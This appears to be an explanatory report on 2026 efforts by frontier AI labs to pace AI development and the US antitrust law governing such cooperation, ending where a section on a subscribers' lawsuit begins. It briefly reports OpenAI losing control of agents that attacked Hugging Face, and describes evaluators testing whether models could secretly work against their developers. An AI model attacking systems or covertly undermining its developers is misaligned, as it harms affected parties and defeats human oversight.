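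On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated" refers to recursive self-improvement. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that they included Amodei, his fellow Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist. By the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

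The signatories wanted governments to make a slowdown possible in case the world needed one, but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, they did not call for a stop or a pause. They signed as individuals, while OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, but neither it nor the employees committed to slowing anything down.

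Amodei's essay of 12 September was more definite. Amodei now wanted a slowdown soon, and he set out three steps towards it.

- Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the lab kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
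- Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- The US and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition in this step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The joint limits remained a proposal. Amodei preferred that the law impose them, but he expected legislation to be slow. He wrote that in the meantime companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

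Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Stan, he said the labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Other sources describe a broader request. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on pace, and The New Indian Express describes one that would let them agree on those limits. With a waiver only to discuss limits, the labs could work one out and ask the government to impose it, whereas a waiver to agree would let them impose it themselves.

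### The replies and the talks

Altman answered the same day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic of recent discussions at OpenAI. He matched Anthropic's one commitment by saying that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-like access, and he endorsed the rest in general terms.

Musk made no commitment. He first responded "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. He later added that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could hold back newly developed capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would cause the loss that the subscribers complain of and do little about the danger that worries Amodei, since the agents that attacked Hugging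 Face were mostly running a model OpenAI had not released. Hassabis also expressed support, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but Google is not known to have made its own commitment in reply.

Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. It is unclear what he meant to do without an exemption. OpenAI would not need one to slow down on its own or to admit evaluators, but it might well need one to agree with Anthropic to slow down.

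The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, which means the talks began before Amodei published his plan. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Lehane compared them to safety cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Anthropic and Google did not respond to requests for comment.

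Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development. But the Greek site Newsbeast noted that the companies had published no joint text and that nobody had clarified whether they were discussing a common pause or timetable. It was also unknown whether they would exchange test results or create a permanent body. Most of what outsiders know about the talks comes from a single executive at one of the three companies, who had an incentive to describe them as harmless.

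Lehane's confidence about the law makes sense if the labs were comparing safety practices, but it would be much bolder if they were agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Some AI companies evidently saw the distinction. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, which they would have had little reason to do if they already felt free to agree on one.

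### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

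- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including checks that they do not hack into other systems
- an internal team to verify that this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that managers fix the problems.

The accord imposes no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though the signatories accepted that Congress might later turn its terms into law. It does not limit the pace of AI development. The companies did not agree on a common auditor or method for testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each can carry out the four layers separately. Their only joint commitment is to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

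The accord also commits companies to less than Altman and Amodei had offered. A company could satisfy it with an auditor who visits once a year and sees only selected documents, since the text does not specify how much access the auditor must have. The table separates what each developer promised from what its leader only supported. A dash means no public promise or statement of support is known.

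| Company | Evaluators with employee-like access | White House accord | Slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Committed | Signed | Proposed joint limits |
| OpenAI | Committed | Signed | Altman endorsed the idea |
| Google | — | Signed | Hassabis expressed support |
| SpaceXAI | — | Signed | Musk backed Amodei but doubted that research would slow |
| Meta | — | Signed | — |

### Evaluators inside the labs

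Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* instead describes the $1 billion as a payment from Anthropic to Accenture. In both accounts, Accenture depends on the company it evaluates, because Anthropic funds its work directly and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

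In October Anthropic also gave six people from METR employee-level access. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative questions its independence because one of its funders, Open Philanthropy, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Despite this connection, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was awkward for the company because its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

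That report came from a separate project that began before the evaluators arrived, but it shows what evaluators can learn from access and the limits on what they can publish. METR's researchers saw internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic then removed a good deal from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Competition law gives Anthropic another reason to withhold such details, since publishing them would tell its competitors how it works. Keeping this evidence from competitors is part of the reason the public has to take METR's conclusions on trust.

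Security specialist Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He contrasts this with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of practice.

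OpenAI moved more slowly, and its relations with evaluators led to conflict. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes Balesni's account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

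On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

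Mowshowitz welcomes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues they fall short of what Altman pledged. Evaluators get the access each assessment needs, whereas an employee can look around and notice problems nobody asked about. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, so it may now be measuring itself against the weaker promise. By December, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not giving evaluators everything it had promised either. He wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both labs have intellectual property to protect and that full access is expensive and inconvenient.

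### Limits on pace

As of early December 2026, no lab had announced an agreement with other labs to limit the pace of development. In his November essay, Amodei listed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement among the principles for a future law, and described the steps Anthropic had already taken as voluntary and unilateral. Outsiders cannot easily rule out a private understanding, particularly because the content of the three-lab talks is unknown.

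The known slowdowns came from single companies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and halted work on its next model. OpenAI had an obvious reason, since it had just lost control of its own agents. Anthropic's six-week delay came later, after its chief executive had called on everyone to slow down, so outsiders have more reason to ask whether it expected anything in return. Neither company has said that its delay depended on the other's.

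METR found that Anthropic had doubled its speed, which is evidence against a slowdown at the company during the period METR studied. But Amodei published his essay while METR was still doing its assessment, so the finding can't show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

A joint limit would also have to apply to something the labs could measure. Amodei's precedent for a speed limit on self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War arms control talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but Amodei concedes that labs may be able to get round limits on inputs. If a lab found a way to train equally capable models with half the computing power, it could build twice as many under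 the same cap. To detect this, an evaluator would have to understand the lab's research as well as measure its electricity use.

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle check such a limit at both labs without revealing either one's secrets to the other. To do so, it would need broader access at OpenAI than a series of separate assessments provides. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have promised only to use an outside auditor of their own choosing.

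## When does cooperation between competitors break US antitrust law?

The labs have not announced a joint limit on how fast they develop AI, so anyone suing over one under Section 1 must first prove that it exists. A judge then decides how strictly to treat the agreement and which of the labs' reasons count in its favour. The leading cases involve cinemas, telephone companies, engineers and cars, and lawyers disagree about how well those cases apply to AI.

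### Proving an agreement

Competitors can make an illegal agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and named all eight on each letter. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing the distributors' best films for less than 25 cents or in double bills. The distributors largely did as he asked, although the government had no proof that they had discussed it with each other. Each knew that the others had received the same letter, and a distributor that complied alone risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business to the rest. The Supreme Court held that competitors who knowingly accept an invitation to join a common plan, and act on it, have conspired.

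Plaintiffs who allege an agreement between competitors now find it harder to get to trial, largely because of the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet customers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. They cited a newspaper report in which one chief executive said that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money but would not be right. The Court ruled that the complaint should not go forward, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory and the same executive had also said that the business made no economic sense.

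According to the legal scholar Max Huffman, the ruling reaffirmed that parallel conduct is legal even when competitors understand that their decisions depend on each other. Plaintiffs therefore look for "plus factors", which the law firm Hogan Lovells describes as evidence tending to exclude the possibility that each company acted alone. Common examples are secret meetings and decisions that would have hurt a company unless its competitors did the same.

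Of the two slowdowns of 2026, Anthropic's would interest a plaintiff more, because the company had said in June that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did. If several labs exchanged such conditional offers and then slowed down, their conduct would begin to resemble that of the film distributors.

A lab could answer that it feared its next model and would have delayed it whatever its competitors did. If sincere, that fear is evidence against an agreement. But the labs have weakened this answer by arguing that slowing down alone achieves little. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is". A plaintiff could ask why Anthropic would accept that result without some assurance from its competitors. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, favours safety cooperation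 and wants the law to allow more of it.

### Public invitations

An invitation to collude that no competitor accepts is not an agreement, but the FTC can still act against it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair methods of competition and does not require proof of a conspiracy. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the subscribers cannot sue under it.

The FTC relied on Section 5 in a 2006 case against Valassis, one of only two publishers of the coupon booklets in American Sunday newspapers. Valassis had been in a price war with the other publisher, News America. On a 2004 call with investment analysts, Valassis's chief executive gave the minimum price his company would now quote to News America's customers. He added that Valassis would return to the price war if News America went after its customers. The FTC treated this as an offer to News America to end the price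 war. Valassis settled without admitting that it had broken the law.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei also publicly asked competitors to limit what they do. But Valassis offered specific terms and threatened to punish competitors that refused, and the FTC saw no legitimate reason to give analysts that much detail. Amodei named no figures, gave public reasons and asked for the government's support. A more precise proposal, such as a lab's promise to keep its training runs below a stated size for as long as its competitors did, would come much closer to what Valassis did.

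### How strictly a court would judge a slowdown

If a plaintiff proves that the labs agreed to slow down, their greatest danger is the per se rule. The rule typically covers agreements between competitors to restrict output, as well as agreements to fix prices or divide markets. The DOJ can prosecute such agreements as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

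Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) concludes that a contract to pause would run a considerable risk of per se treatment because the labs would be agreeing to develop and supply less. Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises companies on such arrangements, thinks hardly any safety justification could save an agreement that a court classed as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to limit competition.

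Judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have rarely seen. They also make an exception for industries that can't offer a product without cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), American colleges had agreed to limit how many of their football games appeared on television. The Supreme Court considered the colleges' reasons because competing teams must agree on rules before they can play, but it still struck down the limits.

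Felstead mentions both exceptions. A pacing agreement is unfamiliar, but in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to make plaintiffs justify the per se rule again for each industry. A judge who saw the pause as an ordinary limit on output could therefore apply the rule without studying the AI industry. The product exception also seems a poor fit, since the labs have sold AI models for years without agreeing on how fast to build them.

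The "quick look" is a shorter inquiry that falls between the per se rule and the full rule of reason. A court uses it when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that the agreement harms customers, and the defendants must then justify the agreement at once. The football case is an early example. The Supreme Court limited the method in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), which concerned a professional body's restrictions on advertisements for discounts. The Court called for a fuller analysis because the restrictions might have protected patients from misleading claims. A court might likewise call for a fuller analysis of a pacing agreement that plausibly gave customers safer models.

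Under the full rule of reason, a plaintiff usually has to show that the labs have enough market power to hurt customers. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that harm is highly unlikely when the partners' combined share is below 20 per cent. Menlo Ventures' estimate of business spending puts Anthropic and OpenAI together far above that share. On OpenRouter, where most activity runs on Chinese open-weight models, an American pause might barely reduce customers' choices. A case over a pacing agreement could depend on whether the court defined the market by spending or by usage.

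### Restrictions that support a joint project

Defendants can avoid the per se rule if their restriction is ancillary, meaning that it serves a larger joint project and the project reasonably needs it. In *Polk Brothers v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers, one selling appliances and the other building materials, built a store together and each promised not to sell some of the other's goods there. Such a promise between unconnected shops would normally be illegal, but a federal appeals court judged this one under the rule of reason because either retailer might have refused to join the project if the other could take its customers.

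*Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI* (Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer, 2026) applies the doctrine to AI partnerships. The question is whether a restriction is reasonably necessary for the benefits the companies claim from working together. Suppose two labs test each other's unreleased models, and each promises that its testers will not work on competing products for six months. The promise restricts competition a little, but without it neither lab would share its model. A promise to charge the same price for the tested models would add nothing to the tests and would fall under the per se rule.

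It is harder to say whether an agreement to pause would break the law. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs' own statements have put them in a difficult legal position. He says antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only then at the intention behind it, and that the labs could have emphasised joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes promising to slow down together from promising to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable.

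But Holland & Knight's second promise differs in substance as well as wording, since each lab could still go as fast as it liked. If the labs kept the promise to slow down and just called it a research project, a court could ask why the research required slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 while competing as hard as before. The labs would need to show that some safety work is impossible at full speed, for instance because each new model makes the last study's results obsolete before anyone can use them.

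The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) warn that some collaborations disguise naked price-fixing and that courts may then judge them too leniently. The institute also observes that sensible wrongdoers avoid public, written agreements, so publishing its terms helps a lab, at least as evidence of its intent. Publication doesn't make the terms legal, however. In *Professional Engineers*, below, the Supreme Court condemned a restriction that was in a published code of ethics.

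Even a genuine joint venture can be illegal under the rule of reason. American Airlines and JetBlue formed an alliance in 2020 and effectively ran most of their flights in and out of Boston and New York as a single airline. Judge Kayatta (2024), writing for a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that the alliance unreasonably restrained competition.

### Public safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered whether competitors may restrain competition to protect the public. The society's code of ethics forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed buildings and bridges.

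The Court refused to consider whether this was true, calling the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better goods and services, so a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute, since many industries sell things that can hurt people. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* recounts that the society also invoked the right to free speech, but the Court still allowed the government to limit such agreements.

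The ruling is a serious obstacle to the simplest defence of a pacing agreement, that the race is unsafe and so the labs must stop racing. But the Court accepted that professional rules may regulate competition in ways that promote it, so a lab can still make a safety argument that doesn't treat competition as bad. Buyers often can't judge for themselves how safe a product is, and if they fear the worst they may buy nothing. A common safety test can give them the confidence to buy and help safer producers win customers.

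In an antitrust case, a judge counts only the benefits that customers care about. Suppose a six-month pause would cost customers $10 billion in delayed improvements and remove a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing the public $2 trillion. The expected saving is $20 billion, so a legislator could reasonably vote for the pause. A judge has to weigh the $10 billion against the benefits to competition, and most of the $20 billion would not count because it would go to people who never bought a subscription. Felstead suggests that judges may have reason to treat AI differently because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. He still expects them to be reluctant to consider an argument that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

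Lawrence tries to frame an AI disaster as an economic loss that a court can count. If a runaway system wrecked the industry, output would fall sharply, so preventing the disaster increases output in the long run. Other cartels have made similar claims. In the 1930s American oil companies bought surplus petrol from small refiners to stop a collapse in prices, and said they were saving the industry from ruinous competition. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). The labs could reply that an AI disaster would harm far more than their own profits, but they would then be relying on benefits outside the market, which Lawrence's argument was meant to avoid.

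Courts have occasionally relaxed antitrust law in an emergency. In *Appalachian Coals* (1933), decided during the Depression, the Supreme Court allowed 137 coal producers to sell through a single agency. Lawyers now treat the decision as an oddity of its time. A lab would be rash to rely on it to defend a pacing agreement, although a judge who had just seen a major AI accident might be more sympathetic to its reasoning.

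### The carmakers' pollution controls

The closest American precedent for the dispute is a lawsuit the DOJ filed in Los Angeles in January 1969 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The DOJ alleged that since 1953 the companies had conspired not to compete over devices that reduced smog-forming pollution from cars. The companies had described their cooperation as a joint effort to solve a public problem and had shared the relevant patents without charging each other.

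According to the government, the carmakers had agreed that none of them would announce or install a new device before the others. One device, which stopped fumes escaping from the crankcase, was ready for nationwide use on 1962 models. The companies allegedly agreed to wait until 1963, though some were willing to go ahead. They also told California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices made by four outside companies, and the carmakers then found they could meet the requirement for 1966.

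The companies settled in the autumn of 1969. Under the consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, they promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls and had to license existing patents free of charge. They did not admit the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The case is therefore evidence of what the DOJ considered illegal but does not bind later judges. Local governments and farmers then sued for damages. A federal appeals court held that farmers could not recover for crops damaged by smog, because they were outside the part of the economy in which the carmakers competed.

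Critics of the labs can cite the carmakers as evidence that competitors who cooperate over a public danger may end up protecting each other from the expense of addressing it. The labs can answer that the carmakers held back a safety technology, while a pacing agreement would hold back the capabilities that create the danger. This difference matters less under Section 1 than it might seem, because both agreements would slow the delivery of improvements to customers. It would matter more under the rule of reason, where the labs could claim a benefit that the carmakers lacked.

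A pacing agreement could also repeat the carmakers' mistake if the labs agreed that none would introduce a new safeguard until all of them could, so that no lab would look careless. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former senior official in the Antitrust Division, said that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose the labs to a charge of fixing quality, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. The labs could reduce this risk by agreeing only on a minimum standard and leaving each lab free to exceed it.

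Outsiders ended the carmakers' alleged delay by inventing their own devices, and open-weight developers might similarly limit the harm from a slowdown by the leading labs. But the outsiders in 1964 made cars cleaner, while an outside developer that ignored a pacing agreement might give customers a better model and also defeat the agreement's purpose.

### Safety standards and petitions

Companies that write a safety standard together can use it to exclude a competitor. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes that protect electric wires inside buildings. Indian Head made them from plastic and wanted a private fire-safety association to approve plastic pipe in its model electrical code. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its meeting, where group leaders with walkie-talkies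 told them how to vote. The association rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390.

The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic pipes were unsafe. It still found the company liable for subverting the standard-setting process, and set damages at $3.8 million before trebling. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment, explaining that private standards can benefit competition when experts set them on the merits, under procedures that stop people with a financial interest from biasing the result.

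The Frontier Model Forum would face this problem if its standards became hard to avoid. Its members all build frontier models, so they would gain the most from a restrictive standard. If the Forum declared that no model was safe unless its developer kept the trained parameters secret, open-weight developers would have a complaint much like Indian Head's, especially if insurers or large customers then refused to use their models.

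Allied Tube also claimed petitioning immunity, arguing that many governments adopted the association's code as law. The immunity comes from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), in which railroads campaigned against the truckers who were taking their freight. They persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, and published material that falsely appeared to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a campaign for government action, even one meant to destroy competitors.

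The Court refused to extend this protection to Allied Tube's conduct, because the association was a private body and the company had packed the association's vote. A group of Washington lawyers who defended poor clients for fees paid by the government together stopped taking new cases until the fees rose. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court held that their boycott was illegal per se, although its target was a government and its cause may have been a good one. Competitors may ask the government for something together, but they may not restrain trade together to get it.

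The labs may therefore lobby Congress jointly for a legal speed limit. Petitioning immunity would not cover a limit they imposed on themselves while Congress debated. Fortune reported that the subscribers make the same distinction. The immunity also does not cover other things competitors tell each other in meetings about lobbying.

Encouragement from officials does not give companies immunity either. In the oil case of 1940, the Supreme Court said that the companies would not have been protected even if government employees had known of their scheme and tolerated it, because only Congress could authorise it. So President Trump's presence at the signing of the White House accord gives the companies no antitrust protection. They have little need for protection when adopting the four layers of control, since each company can do so alone, but they may need to be careful at the regular meetings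 the accord calls for.

### What the research statute covers

Congress has made antitrust law more lenient toward some joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a research statute in 1984 and gained its present name in 1993, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the DOJ and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. A group of labs that had cost its customers $100 million would then owe $100 million instead of $300 million. In some circumstances, the court may also make a losing plaintiff pay the venture's legal fees.

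The statute's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks this would probably cover labs that designed attack tests together or exchanged benchmarks. But he points out that the statute guarantees rule-of-reason review to people who make or perform a contract, so an informal exchange between researchers might not qualify.

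The statute does not cover competitors who exchange information about prices, costs or sales that their project doesn't need, restrict the marketing of their products, or divide markets. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that an agreed pause would probably fall outside the statute because it restricts output. The statute also generally excludes limits on members' research outside the joint project, except those needed to protect confidential information. This exclusion fits a pause better, because two labs that promised to stop training new models would be limiting that kind of research.

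An agreement that the statute excludes is not automatically illegal. A court would judge it as it would any other agreement, but the labs would lose the statute's guarantee of the rule of reason and its limit on damages. Congress extended the statute to standards bodies in 2004, but the extension does not protect the companies that take part in them. To qualify, a body must be open to interested parties and balance their interests, which a forum that admits only frontier developers might struggle to show.

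Labs could also once rely on the DOJ and FTC's 2000 guidelines, which said that the agencies would normally not challenge a research venture if at least three other independent efforts could do similar work. Felstead doubts that this would have helped the frontier labs, though it might have helped a venture between Anthropic and OpenAI, which would leave Google, Meta and SpaceXAI outside. A venture of four would leave only one American competitor. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and on 23 February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

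### From threat data to an agreed pause

The table applies these rules to five kinds of cooperation, starting with the one that restricts competition least. The risks are estimates, because no American court has ruled on any of these kinds of cooperation between AI labs.

| Conduct | What the labs no longer decide alone | Special protection | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Nothing | Exemption for cyber threats, while in force | Rule of reason | Low |
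| Joint testing | How to run the joint tests | Research statute | Rule of reason | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones |
| Common safety standards | The minimum safety of a product | Research statute, for the standards body only | Rule of reason | Depends on the process |
| Common release thresholds | When a model is ready to sell | None clearly available | Disputed | High |
| Agreed pause | Whether to keep developing | None | Per se or rule of reason | Highest |

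#### Threat data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or help each other defend against them. It does not permit them to exchange prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. Data on an attempt to steal a model's parameters would fit the exemption well. A series of prompts that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon fits less clearly, since the victim is not a computer system. Congress let the statute lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it for a limited time, so a lab cannot assume the exemption will last.

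The labs would probably be safe under antitrust law without it, because sharing a warning about an attack leaves each of them free to compete. It is unclear whether they are using this legal room. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* criticizes American companies for not working together to stop foreign developers from copying their models through distillation, though some labs have shared data on such attempts.

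#### Joint testing

Joint tests of models already on sale reveal little that a paying customer couldn't find out. Felstead suspects that fear of antitrust regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their joint tests to released models in 2025. A competitor's staff who test an unreleased model learn what is coming and perhaps when, and can tell their managers how much time they have before its release. An independent tester avoids most of this problem by reporting only the dangers it finds.

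Even some opponents of regulation favour protection for this kind of work. In its comments to the agencies, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z 2026) asks for safe harbours for joint evaluation of AI and for sharing data on misuse, but wants exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans to remain highly suspect. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, asks for clearer guidance on safety testing and standards. Both have reason to welcome looser rules in general, but neither asks the agencies to approve a pause.

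#### Standards and release thresholds

Common standards carry more antitrust risk when they determine release dates. If every lab must test a model for cyberattack skills before selling it, labs can still test faster and release sooner. Suppose they agreed instead that nobody would sell a model that succeeded in more than 20 per cent of simulated attacks until an agreed safeguard was ready. If the safeguard was ready in June, a lab that finished such a model in March would have to wait with everyone else and would lose the reward for being first.

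Holland & Knight describes checkpoints of this kind as one form Amodei's joint limits could take. They are easier to defend than a plain slowdown because they tie the delay to a measured danger. A court would still ask whether a less restrictive rule would work, such as publishing each model's score and letting its developer decide whether to release it. The Seoul promises of 2024 were legally safer because each company set its own thresholds, but they gave no company a guarantee about what its competitors would do.

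#### Pauses triggered by a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and other labs should pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of four versions. The risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and considerable if the labs sign a contract. If a law required the pause, the labs would be obeying it and not conspiring.

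In the remaining version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when any one model fails. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a contract between the labs, particularly if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests. But the film distributors were held liable in 1939 even though their contracts were separate. Each lab would sign because it knew that the others were signing, and the auditor would link the labs as the cinema manager linked the distributors.

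Stopping every lab when one fails also makes the restriction much larger. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing a test in any quarter. If only the lab that failed had to stop, each would pause in one quarter out of ten. If one failure stopped everyone, all five would pause in about 41 per cent of quarters (1 − 0.9⁵). An auditor could reduce this by stopping only the models likely to share the fault, which would also make the agreement easier to justify.

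Felstead finds that an agreement to pause becomes easier to prove in court as it becomes more effective. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating give each lab reason to trust the others, but they would also give a plaintiff evidence of the agreement's terms. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but the labs would have little reason to rely on it.

#### Where the lawyers differ

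Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, argues that the labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Felstead agrees that most safety cooperation would probably survive a lawsuit, but worries that labs will avoid it anyway. Even a lab that expects to win may face years of litigation, the risk of treble damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy. It is hard to tell from outside how much this deters the labs, since they have cooperated on threats and testing despite the risk. Holland & Knight writes mainly about pacing, which it thinks existing law protects only partially, and recommends that companies talk to the government first.

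## What does the subscribers' lawsuit claim, and how strong is it?

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026. They claim that on 12 September the leaders of four competing labs agreed to improve their products more slowly.

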